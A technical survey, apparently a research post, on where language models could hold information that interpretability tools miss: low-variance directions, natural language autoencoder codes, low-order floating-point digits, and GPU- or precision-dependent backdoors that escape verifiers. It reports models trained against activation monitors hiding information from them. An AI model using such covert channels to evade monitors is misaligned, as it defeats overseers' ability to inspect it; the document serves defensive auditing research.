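Language models concentrate their variance far more than these small networks do. In GPT-2, Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that just 2 of the residual stream's 768 directions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Salfati then kept only the highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, for which lower is better:

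| Directions kept | 8 | 64 | 256 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | about 95% | about 99% | about 99.9% | 100% |
| Perplexity | 3,441 | 524 | 145 | 47 |

Discarding the last 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity. In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 directions with the most variance halfway through the network with the 128 that best predicted the output of the final block. The two sets overlapped by 4%, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 3%, so high-variance directions were barely more likely than random ones to be among the most predictive.

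Salfati proposes a simple formula:

$$\text{importance} = \text{variance} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity here means how much the prediction changes when a direction is nudged by a small, fixed amount. It was roughly equal across all 768 directions, and Salfati concludes that importance must be spread broadly. But the formula multiplies this uniform quantity by a concentrated one, which gives a concentrated result, so it implies the opposite. The perplexity figures are better evidence because they show that the low-variance directions matter as a group, though not that any one of them carries a separate message.

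A component can also escape notice because the output layer gives it very little weight. GPT-2's confidence neurons write into such directions. The logit lens, a common tool, applies the output layer to a hidden state partway through the network and lists the highest-scoring words, so anything in these directions has almost no effect on the list. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) examined the 5% of directions to which LLaMa2's output layer gives the least weight, on the suspicion that a model might keep long-range information there, where it wouldn't interfere with the next word.

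In the 13-billion-parameter model, filtering out the weakly read directions did more harm than filtering out random directions, up to about layer 20 to 25 of 40. But the weakly read directions mainly served as an attention sink. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, and when nothing in the text is relevant, it puts the excess on the first token. Layer 3 marks the first token for this by writing a large vector almost entirely into the weakly read directions.

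To test this account, Cancedda replaced the weakly read part of each hidden state with the same part from another text at the same position. The first token's state is identical in every text, so the swap changed every state except that one. The sharp damage from losing the weakest 5% disappeared, but it came back when Cancedda filtered the first token alone. This is good evidence against a general store of long-range content in these directions. But the test measured average prediction on 405 ordinary prompts, so a signal that appeared in one text in a million would have made no visible difference.

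### When one direction swamps the score

The vector on LLaMa2's first token is an example of a wider pattern called massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few tokens. They can put nearly all of a model's variance into one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. It held 97% in GPT-2, which probably explains much of Salfati's result. The "last 5%" of the variance there contains most of what distinguishes one ordinary word from another.

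Variance explained is the usual score for a sparse autoencoder, and massive activations can make it almost meaningless. Let $w$ be the leading direction's share of the variance, and let $U$ be the fraction that the autoencoder fails to explain. Then

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{leading}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{content}}$$

where "content" is the term that Delisle and Tan use for everything outside the leading direction. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced the leading direction almost exactly, so the first term was close to zero. Content made up only about 0.11% of the total variance. The autoencoders left 33.0% of it unexplained, but a third of 0.11% is about 0.04%, and so the reported score was 99.96%. It understated the error on content by a factor of about 890.

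The same direction distorts rankings of which features matter. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's autoencoder features by how much removing each one damaged the model. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The autoencoder can build the leading direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run arrives at a different one. An investigator who examined only the top-ranked features would therefore mostly be studying features that another training run would not reproduce.

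They fix this by removing the leading direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards. This cut the error on content by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by no more than 4.9% for the other models. They also tried whitening with a small constant on Qwen. In that comparison, whitening reduced the error on content by 39.4%, against 37.6% for removing the leading direction, but it raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard value. Someone who looked only at total variance explained would therefore have rejected the autoencoder that reconstructed the content most accurately.

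Not every published autoencoder has this problem. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of the unexplained share of content to the unexplained share of total variance in several public collections. The median ratio was 98.8 for Qwen Scope, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and close to 1 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2. Qwen Scope's creators had removed extreme states before training. When Delisle and Tan similarly removed about 0.8% of the states, Qwen Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03. Excluding the first token is enough for Llama-3.1-8B, where the leading direction's share falls from 97% to 3%, but not for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stays at 99.7%.

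A score for content alone is less misleading, but it still weights errors by variance. An autoencoder can ignore a signal with 0.01% of the content variance and its error will barely increase. An unexplained third of the content also doesn't mean that a third of the model's thoughts are hidden, since some of it may be noise.

### Turning hidden states into text

Natural language autoencoders rebuild hidden states from ordinary text instead of from a list of learned directions. Anthropic researchers introduced them in May 2026, and the company uses them when auditing models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of language models that start as copies of the one under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state in place of one token in its prompt and writes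 a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to reproduce the original hidden state.

Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a hidden state as input. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the text and guessed what a model would be thinking about at that point. This got the pair to between 30% and 40% of the variance. Next they trained the two models together to minimise

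$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $z$ is the description and AR is the reconstructor. The finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance. All the hidden states had unit length, so the method discards overall scale from the start.

This leaves 20% to 40% of the variance, far more than the 0.01% in the toy example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning the model can't put it into words. Their example is a backdoor whose trigger other tools can detect but the model can't describe. They call the concern speculative and say it hasn't obviously been a barrier in their audits so far.

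The descriptions do reveal information that is missing from the model's answers. In one test, auditing agents with access to a natural language autoencoder worked out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, without seeing its training data. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For nearly every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text itself.

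But a better reconstruction doesn't always mean a more useful description. Bazzani and Mossing, the latter also an author of the original work, tracked a range of tests over 500 training steps. Every score rose sharply in the first 100. After that, the descriptions became less informative about historical period and about the methods behind the model's answers to mathematics problems, even while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest this is variance bias again, with training possibly replacing information that contributes little to the reconstruction with information that contributes more.

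*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), an outside test, found a clearer case of missing information. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with hints in the prompt, then answered them again without the hints, to show when a hint had caused the answer. A simple linear probe could recover from the hidden state whether it had, but the text descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little about its effect.

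### Codes in the descriptions

The verbaliser and reconstructor are trained together, so they could also hide information by developing a private code in which a description means one thing to the reconstructor and something else to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the descriptions in ways that preserve their meaning: paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the recovered variance only slightly, and the loss didn't grow as training went on. Summarising the descriptions reduced the recovered variance much more, but summaries also remove legitimate information.

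They find little evidence of hidden codes in their models, but think enough further training would probably produce them. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score rose.

These tests would catch a code that depends on exact wording, but they could miss one that depends on which claims the verbaliser makes, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the claims. Many of those claims are false. Given a text about Korean historical records, for instance, a description might name a specific source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the topic affected the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. So a false detail can still be informative to the reconstructor. This falls well short of a deliberate code, but it makes the literal meaning of a description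 a poor guide to what the description conveys.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule such codes out. Let $\sigma$ be any reversible rule for replacing one description with another. If the verbaliser applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it, then

$$\text{AR}(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))) = \text{AR}(z)$$

and the score stays exactly the same. The verbaliser could write "rewarded" wherever it would have written "punished", and the reverse, and a human reader would be wrong every time. The proof shows that such a pair could exist, and leaves open how likely training is to produce one.

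Denamganaï therefore also tested released autoencoders by giving their descriptions to a reconstructor from a different model family, which couldn't have learned any private code. The new reconstructor did no worse than the original for Qwen, but the original did better in some tests for Gemma, which suggests that Gemma's descriptions relied partly on a private code.

A bigger problem than those conventions was that the descriptions were much better at showing which conversation a hidden state came from than at settling the details. Denamganaï asked an AI judge to tell a true account of a conversation from versions with one or two altered claims. Using the description, the judge closed only 12% of the gap between an uninformed guess and a perfect ranking for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. Using the transcript, it closed 92% to 100%. A description is therefore a good source of hypotheses for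 an investigator, but its failure to mention something is weak evidence that the thing is absent.

### Searching what a tool leaves out

To find what a tool misses when it rebuilds hidden states, an investigator can subtract the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the original $x$ and fit a probe to the remainder, $r = x - \hat{x}$. If a probe can predict the property in question from the remainder but not from the reconstruction, the tool is missing that property. Several values of the whitening constant are worth trying. A whitened probe with thousands of inputs can easily fit noise, so the results need to hold on new texts and disappear when the investigator shuffles the training labels.

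It helps to set aside tokens with massive activations first. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm, and each removed about the same small share of states. The excluded tokens are worth checking separately, since they could also contain a message.

To find out whether the model uses what the probe found, the investigator can run the same kind of swap as for norms, this time combining the reconstruction from prompt A with the remainder from prompt B:

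$$x_A' = \hat{x}_A + r_B$$

If it does, the output should move towards B's behaviour. Remainders from prompts that share A's value of the property serve as a control, because they cause the same general disruption without changing the suspected message. A negative result from one position or layer is weak evidence, since the network may hold a second copy of the message elsewhere. Another problem, which Lampinen and colleagues point out, is that researchers usually intervene on directions that a variance-based tool has already picked out. Swapping the whole remainder avoids this, but doesn't show which part of it mattered.

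How much a clean result counts as evidence depends on how the model was trained. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that models trained against activation monitors learned to move information to where the monitors didn't detect it. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developers ever used a monitor's output as a training signal and, if they did, shouldn't treat that monitor's scores as independent evidence.

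All of these probes need labels, so the investigator must already suspect what the model might be hiding. Without a suspicion, the investigator can still replace hidden states with their reconstructions and record which behaviours change. A large change on one kind of task shows that the reconstructions leave out something the model uses there, which suggests a property to probe for next.

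## Checking the low-order digits

A linear probe can't extract the last binary digit of an entry, just as it can't extract the 2 from 3.72, so a message stored in such digits could go unnoticed. For the model to use the message, it would have to survive numerical errors and reach a later layer that can read it, and training would have to find the scheme.

### Why different prompts give different states

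Hidden states contain a lot of information about the text that produced them. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that transformer language models are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always produce different hidden states at the last token. "Almost surely" means that exceptions exist, but randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of producing one.

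In a toy model with a single weight $\theta$, suppose the state is $1 + \theta$ for prompt A and $1 + \theta^2$ for prompt B. The two states are equal only if $\theta$ is 0 or 1. If $\theta$ is drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance that it is 0 or 1 is zero.

In a real transformer, the difference between two states is a smooth, real-analytic function of billions of weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making an attention head look at the first token where the prompts differ. They also show that a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can't move a region of weights with volume into a set without volume, so training doesn't create collisions either.

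They tested the result on six models with 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same state. Halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.129 apart, while a collision was defined as a distance below 0.000001. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided.

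If every prompt has its own state, it should be possible to recover the prompt from the state. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position in turn, using gradients to choose which tokens to try first. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, including some made of random tokens. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and recovering it took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when tokens were tried in random order.

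Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) confirmed that this works in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They ran the released SIPIT code on 100 ten-token prompts and recovered every one. Their own slower method recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. Its errors were mostly common function words, which have many close neighbours among the model's token vectors.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof applies to real numbers, which have unlimited digits. In bfloat16, the toy model's two states both round to 1 for any $\theta$ between 0 and about 0.0039, so there is now a real chance of a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues say that quantization can produce collisions.

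Some collisions are unavoidable. A bfloat16 state with 4,096 entries takes up 65,536 bits, so it has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. There are therefore more 3,900-token prompts than states, so some prompts must share a state. The tests have never found such a pair because finding one by chance would be hopeless.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured how much rounding it takes to cause collisions in practice. There were none among the test prompts in bfloat16, or after the saved states had been rounded to 8 bits per entry. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding grid had to stretch to each layer's largest value, so a few very large entries may have pushed many small ones to zero.

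The same work gives a condition that rules out collisions. Rounding to a grid with step $\delta$ moves each of $d$ entries by at most $\delta/2$, so it moves the whole state by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two states therefore can't collide if they are more than $\sqrt{d}\,\delta$ apart, which is $64\delta$ for a state with 4,096 entries.

Rounding a model's weights changes the function the model computes but leaves its states in their usual format. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, and the closest states were further apart than before rounding. SIPIT also recovered every prompt from two models with 4-bit weights. In theory, SIPIT tolerates any error smaller than half the distance between the states of the two most similar candidate tokens.

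These results provide little evidence about the last digits in particular. If prompts still have different states after rounding to 8 bits, the coarser digits are enough to tell them apart.

These results also don't show that a model uses the information in its states. The theorem holds even for a network with random weights, which hasn't learned to use anything. A state that identifies the whole prompt contains, in principle, the answer to every question about the prompt, including questions the model can't answer. SIPIT recovers the text by running the model again for each candidate token, which a later layer can't do.

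*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to the model's output probabilities. If the extension holds, those probabilities also identify the prompt when given to enough digits, but that would not be evidence that they contain a deliberate message.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) also gives direct evidence that the differences identifying a prompt aren't concentrated where the prediction is most sensitive. Bell found the 128 directions in which a small change to the state most affected the prediction error, then measured how much of the distance between different prompts lay in those directions. Across ten models, the share was close to $\sqrt{128/d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the state. For 4,096 entries, that is about 18%. A random set of 128 directions would capture about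 the same share.

### Numerical noise between runs and machines

The last digits of a hidden state depend on more than the prompt, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Each entry is a sum of thousands of products, which a graphics processor adds in groups before combining their totals. Processors usually keep running totals in a finer format than bfloat16, which keeps the differences small. But they round the total when they store it, and a tiny difference can change the stored number to the neighbouring value.

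The grouping depends on the hardware, the software and the batch, which is the set of prompts that the processor handles together. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), results vary on a single graphics processor because of batch size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the service.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, measured such differences in models that turn a text into a single vector for searching:

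| Arithmetic | What changed between runs | Largest change in any entry |
|---|---|---|
| float32 (PyTorch) | Batch size | about 0.0000001 |
| float32 (ONNX Runtime) | Type of processor | 0.00000019 |
| float16 | Batch size | about 0.0001 |
| 8-bit integers, scaled for each batch | Other texts in the batch | up to 0.03 |

These vectors have length 1 and several hundred entries, so a typical entry is only a few hundredths and the change in the last row is very large. In that setup, the other texts in the batch help set the rounding grid, so one person's input can alter another person's numbers, which is itself a possible covert channel.

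The coarser digits were much more stable. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis computed float32 vectors with the smaller of their two models on both a GPU and a CPU. After they rounded every entry to 8 bits, about 99% of the vectors matched in every entry.

The best measurements for language models in bfloat16 come from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking that a company is running the model it says it is. The paper compares hidden states computed while the model generated text token by token with those computed by processing the finished text in one go. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the exponent differed in 8.5% of all entries, including 2.4% of the 2,048 largest entries in each state and about 15% of the 2,048 smallest. Some of the smallest entries are what remains after large numbers nearly cancel, so a slight change in those large numbers can alter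 the entries completely or turn them into exact zeros.

In the worst cases, even large entries had last digits that varied between runs. Ong and colleagues compared the 128 largest entries across two types of graphics processor. Where the exponents matched, the fractions differed by an average of 6.3 ULPs in the worst comparison, and by 5.2 ULPs in the worst comparison between runs on the same type of processor. A difference of that size makes the last two or three of the seven fraction bits unreliable.

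Such differences can grow until they change what the model writes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied between setups. For one model that writes out long chains of reasoning, the standard deviation was 8.4 percentage points on four processors in bfloat16. For two models that give shorter answers, it was 1.9 points.

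This noise is repeatable. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis got identical results when they repeated a run with nothing changed. Within a single run, each layer also receives exactly the digits that the previous layer stored, so the difficulty for a hidden code is in writing the message. The layer that writes it has no information about how the batch will affect the rounding, so it can't reliably control which last digit will be stored. This obstacle largely disappears on fixed hardware with a fixed batch.

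Investigators should run each prompt several times in different batches before examining the low-order digits, because digits that change between those runs can't be carrying a message that depends only on the prompt.

### How many bits survive the noise

Claude Shannon worked out in the 1940s how much information a noisy number can carry. Suppose a sender has $n$ entries to write in, the signal in each has average power $S$ (its average squared size), and noise adds an average power $N$. The noise turns each message from a point into a small ball of possible results, with radius about $\sqrt{nN}$. Together, all the results lie in a large ball of radius about $\sqrt{n(S+N)}$. To be told apart reliably, messages need small balls that barely overlap. The volume of an $n$-dimensional ball grows with the $n$th power of its radius, so the number of small balls that fit is at most about

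$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{n(S+N)}}{\sqrt{nN}}\right)^{n} = \left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)^{n/2}$$

Taking the base-2 logarithm gives the number of bits, and dividing by $n$ gives the capacity of each entry:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Shannon showed that codes can come arbitrarily close to this limit, at least when the noise is independent from entry to entry and follows a bell curve.

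A bfloat16 state with 4,096 entries stores 65,536 bits. If the noise is 1% of the signal's amplitude, its power is one ten-thousandth of the signal's. Each entry can then carry $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(10{,}001)$, or about 6.6 bits, and the whole state about 27,000. In bfloat16, 1% of an entry is between 1.3 and 2.6 ULPs, so the assumed noise is moderate compared with the worst cases Ong and colleagues found. Noise ten times as large would reduce the capacity by another 3.3 bits per entry.

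But most of those 27,000 bits belong to the model's ordinary content, and a hidden message must be much weaker than that content to stay in the low-order digits. If the message's amplitude equals that of the noise, $S/N$ is 1 and each entry carries half a bit, for a total of 2,048 bits per state, enough to spell out about 120 tokens. At a tenth of the noise amplitude, the capacity falls to 29 bits per state, which leaves the channel very weak but, as Lampson warned, still open.

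These figures assume that the reader can remove the ordinary content. If it can't, the content acts as noise, and a message with 1% of the content's amplitude could carry about 0.3 bits across the entire state. A hidden code is therefore far more useful in directions that the content doesn't use, where the whitened probes for small components might find it.

### How a layer would have to read a digit

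Even a stable digit is awkward for a neural network to read. Between 1 and 2, the last bit of a bfloat16 number flips at each of 128 steps. To read this bit, a layer would need a function that rises and falls 64 times over that range. Building such a function in one layer takes on the order of a hundred neurons for a single entry. Removing the larger digits one at a time takes fewer neurons but more layers.

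Normalisation makes matters worse, because it divides the state by a number that varies from prompt to prompt. The values 1.984375 and 1.9921875 are neighbours in bfloat16 and differ in their last bit. Dividing them by 1.9 gives 1.0444 and 1.0485, which both round to 1.046875. If the layer receives its normalised copy in bfloat16, that bit is lost. A different divisor might keep the two values distinct, but it could still flip the bit.

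These problems would be less severe for a code made of faint patterns across many entries. Dividing by a common factor preserves such a pattern, and the rounding errors in different entries partly cancel. This makes it the more plausible kind of code that fits into the low-order digits. Researchers can make small changes to hidden states to test whether later layers would respond to it.

### Stable regions and error correction

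In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved gradually from one hidden state to another. They recorded the states of prompts A and B at the last token after the first layer, then ran the rest of the model on prompt A with its state replaced by

$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each value they measured how far the final hidden state had moved.

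For unrelated prompts, the output barely moved at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, then barely moved again. It would have moved steadily if the model responded equally to every small change. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Models with random weights responded almost steadily, and the jumps grew sharper during training. The jumps were also sharper in larger Qwen2 and OLMo models. Gemma was an exception among the other models they tried.

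A faint code that shifts the model slightly away from a normal state therefore mostly fades before it reaches the output. But small differences can get through when they correspond to something the model distinguishes. In the smallest Qwen2 model, for example, the output moved almost steadily between two prompts that differed only in a closely related last word, such as "mist" and "dust".

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether this robustness depends on the direction of the change. The idea comes from a theory of how networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts' directions then overlap slightly, so each active concept disturbs the others. A network that computes with these concepts needs to suppress the disturbances while preserving real signals.

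They took states from layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and rotated each one towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same. As they increased the angle, they recorded when the change in the second-to-last layer passed a threshold. To get a direction for a concept such as gender, they subtracted the average state for one set of sentences from the average for a matching set, for example "He ran home" and "She ran home". They repeated the test with mixtures of two directions.

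Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the sizes of the two parts of a mixture, and let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the sizes at which each direction passes the threshold alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{u_1}{t_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{u_2}{t_2}\right)^p = 1$$

If the exponent $p$ is 2, a mixture takes effect as easily as either pure direction, so the pure directions aren't special. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to be pushed further. The median $p$ was 2.30 for concept directions, 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, 2.02 for random directions and 1.97 for principal components. The result for concept directions held in all six models tested, and $p$ fell steadily to 2 as concept directions were rotated towards random ones.

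The difference between exponents of 2 and 2.3 is real but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as a pure one, or 1.05 times when $p$ is 2.3. If the same rule held for many directions at once, a change spread evenly over 4,096 concept directions would need to be about 1.7 times as large. The true figure may be higher, because the measured directions only approximate the model's own. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for imprecise ones. With an exponent of 3, the change spread over 4,096 directions would have to be 4 times as large.

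So a code spread over arbitrary directions is at a disadvantage, but mixing alone weakens it by only a small factor. The bigger problem is that the code makes only small changes to the state. Changing every entry of a bfloat16 state by one ULP rotates the state by about 0.3 degrees. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma towards themes such as poverty, they used rotations of 20 to 30 degrees.

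They also suggest that the flat response might come from a general robustness the model learned, or that the later layers might pull unusual states back towards familiar ones. Either would also weaken a faint code. But all of these measurements come from models that had no known reason to use such a code. If training had taught a later layer to read a particular faint direction, that direction would be one of the model's features, and the model might pass it on as it does its other features.

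An investigator can test a model with the same kind of swap as for norms and small components. The swapped state keeps the sign, exponent and leading fraction bits from prompt A's state, but takes the last two or three bits of every entry from prompt B's. Both prompts should run in the same batch arrangement. If the output moves towards B's behaviour, and random bits in the same places don't do this, later computation depends on those digits. If neither swap changes the output, the model isn't using those digits at that layer for the prompts tested.

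### Can training find such a code?

Ordinary training gets no signal that would help it exploit the jumps caused by rounding, because backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, ignores rounding. It calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, using the formulas of exact arithmetic. Suppose a layer computes $w \times x$ and gets 1.001, which bfloat16 stores as 1. Raising $w$ very slightly leaves the stored value at 1, so the true slope is zero, but backpropagation calculates a slope of $x$. It also misses the sudden jump when the stored value changes from 1 to 1.0078125.

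OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) showed that a different training method can exploit the arithmetic. A linear network only multiplies and adds, so in exact arithmetic any stack of layers is equivalent to a single layer. But float32 has a smallest normal number, $m$, of about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, and the software in this experiment replaced most results below it with zero, which is called underflow. Adding $0.4m$ and $0.5m$ therefore gives zero, which stays zero when multiplied by $1/m$, but multiplying each by $1/m$ before adding gives 0.9. Underflow thus acts as a threshold below which most signals become zero, a nonlinear step that linear networks otherwise lack.

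OpenAI trained a linear network with three layers of weights to recognise handwritten digits, scaling its internal values down until they were close to the underflow threshold. It used evolution strategies, a training method that makes many small random changes to the weights, runs each altered network and moves the weights towards the changes that scored best. The scores reflect the computer's actual arithmetic, including underflow. The network reached 96.7% accuracy on test images and over 99% on training images, compared with 92% and 94% for the same design trained by backpropagation.

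The comparison changed the scale of the internal values as well as the training method, so the difference can't be credited to evolution strategies alone. The result does show that a network can use a side effect of its number format to compute. But the researchers chose the scale to make that possible, and the hidden states of language models are far larger than $10^{-38}$. Low-order digits would probably be harder to exploit than underflow, because rounding produces many tiny steps instead of one large threshold, and random changes to the weights that are larger than those steps tend to average them out.

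Developers train nearly all language models with backpropagation, but some parts of the process depend on the computer's actual arithmetic, including its rounding errors. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what the model actually wrote, which rounding can affect. The usual algorithms then update the weights with backpropagation, so the reward can reinforce an output that rounding helped to produce, but the gradients don't indicate how to change the weights to exploit the rounding. Choosing the best of several trained versions is a mild form of evolution, though with far too few candidates to build an elaborate code. An investigator should take low-order codes more seriously if developers used evolution strategies for a substantial part of the training.

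Backpropagation ignores only the rounding itself. It still distinguishes 3.72 from 3.73, and it can train a network to write and read small differences if that reduces the training error. The recurrent networks that stored sequences in layers of decreasing magnitude learned to do so by ordinary gradient training in bfloat16. Such a code can shrink until its smallest symbols are comparable in size to the rounding errors. The rounding errors then begin to corrupt the code, and making it larger again would reduce the training error.

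There seems to be no published example of a language model that developed a low-order code unprompted. The known networks that respond to rounding differences, such as those with hardware-triggered backdoors, do so because researchers designed them that way. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that such codes don't exist, since the usual probes and autoencoders would probably miss one. The better reasons for doubt are that the digits are unstable, normalisation scrambles them, and backpropagation doesn't account for the rounding steps that define them.

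## Running the same model on different number formats and hardware

The last digits of a hidden state vary between machines even without tampering, but someone who controls a model's weights can make that variation change what the model does. Quantization alters the numbers much more, which gives them more room to do this. Either way, a model could pass every test on one setup and misbehave on another. A probe reading its hidden states during the tests might have nothing to detect, because the model misbehaves only on the other setup.

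### One set of weights, many functions

The exact value of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 1, but a computer working from left to right in single precision (float32) gets 0. Just above $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, float32 can store only even numbers. $2^{24} + 1$ is halfway between two of them and rounds down to $2^{24}$, so subtracting $2^{24}$ gives 0. Double precision, a 64-bit format with 52 fraction bits, can store $2^{24} + 1$ exactly, so the result is 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts first.

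Since the precision and the order of addition depend on the machine, Szász and colleagues distinguish the ideal network, $f(x;\theta)$, from the deployed one, $r(x;\theta,\mathcal{E})$, where $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the weights and $\mathcal{E}$ the environment. The environment includes the number format, the chip, the software and the batch size. The same weights give a slightly different function in each environment.

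Möller and colleagues took a grid of 10,000 numbers, all equal to 0.01, and used matrix multiplication to add up their squares on two NVIDIA graphics processors. The answer should be 1, but an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, which are 1 and 16 units in the last place (ULPs) too low. In an ordinary classifier, a difference this small matters only when two labels almost tie.

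### Proofs about the ideal network

A verifier tries to prove that a network has some property for a whole range of inputs, for example that no slight change to a photograph can alter the label the network gives it. To do this, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the network's scores. The verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the result of exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed network can produce. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

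For example, a verifier working in double precision calculates that the earlier sum, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, has lower and upper bounds of 1, which is correct for the ideal network. But a deployed network that uses single precision and adds first gets 0, which is outside those bounds. Giving the verifier more digits would only make it more accurate about the ideal network, not the deployed one. Matching the deployed network's precision isn't enough either, because a single-precision verifier that subtracts first still gets 1.

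Standard bounds hold if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the deployed network. But the order is often unknown and can change from run to run, so the verifier would have to cover the smallest and largest results that any order can give. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't reliably find the smallest result. They suspect no efficient method exists for the general case.

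To test real verifiers, they altered a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Three other versions responded to the order of addition and differed in how many orders would reveal the problem to a verifier. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations:

| Altered network responds to | Configurations that caught it |
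|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to catch | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 10 |

They attribute the four successes on the harder network to luck, since those verifiers may have used wider bounds or an order that happened to expose the behaviour. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments they tried, so the verifiers' failure there is only a gap in the proof.

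The easiest network shows the risk of relying on tests instead of proofs. On one graphics processor with the same software, it got 0.11% of images right when they arrived one at a time and 98.11% when they arrived in batches of ten. Someone who tested it only in batches of ten would have missed the failure.

Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, but they expect that such a verifier would need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of addition. They also mention keeping rounding errors within known limits by using fixed-point arithmetic, which gives every value the same number of digits after the point.

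### Backdoors that depend on the graphics processor

Möller and colleagues built narrower backdoors, each of which makes a model label one chosen picture differently on two devices. They used an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000 and a second A100 that software had divided into virtual parts. For each pair of devices, they made 100 attempts on each of three image classifiers: ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer.

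The success rate averaged over each device's pairings was at least 94% in float32 and at least 99.75% in the two 16-bit formats, with the same exception in each. The whole A100 and the divided one gave bit-identical results for ResNet-18, and no attempt succeeded on that pair. For the other two classifiers, dividing the processor changed the arithmetic enough for the backdoor to work. The gap between formats is small, so higher precision offers little protection.

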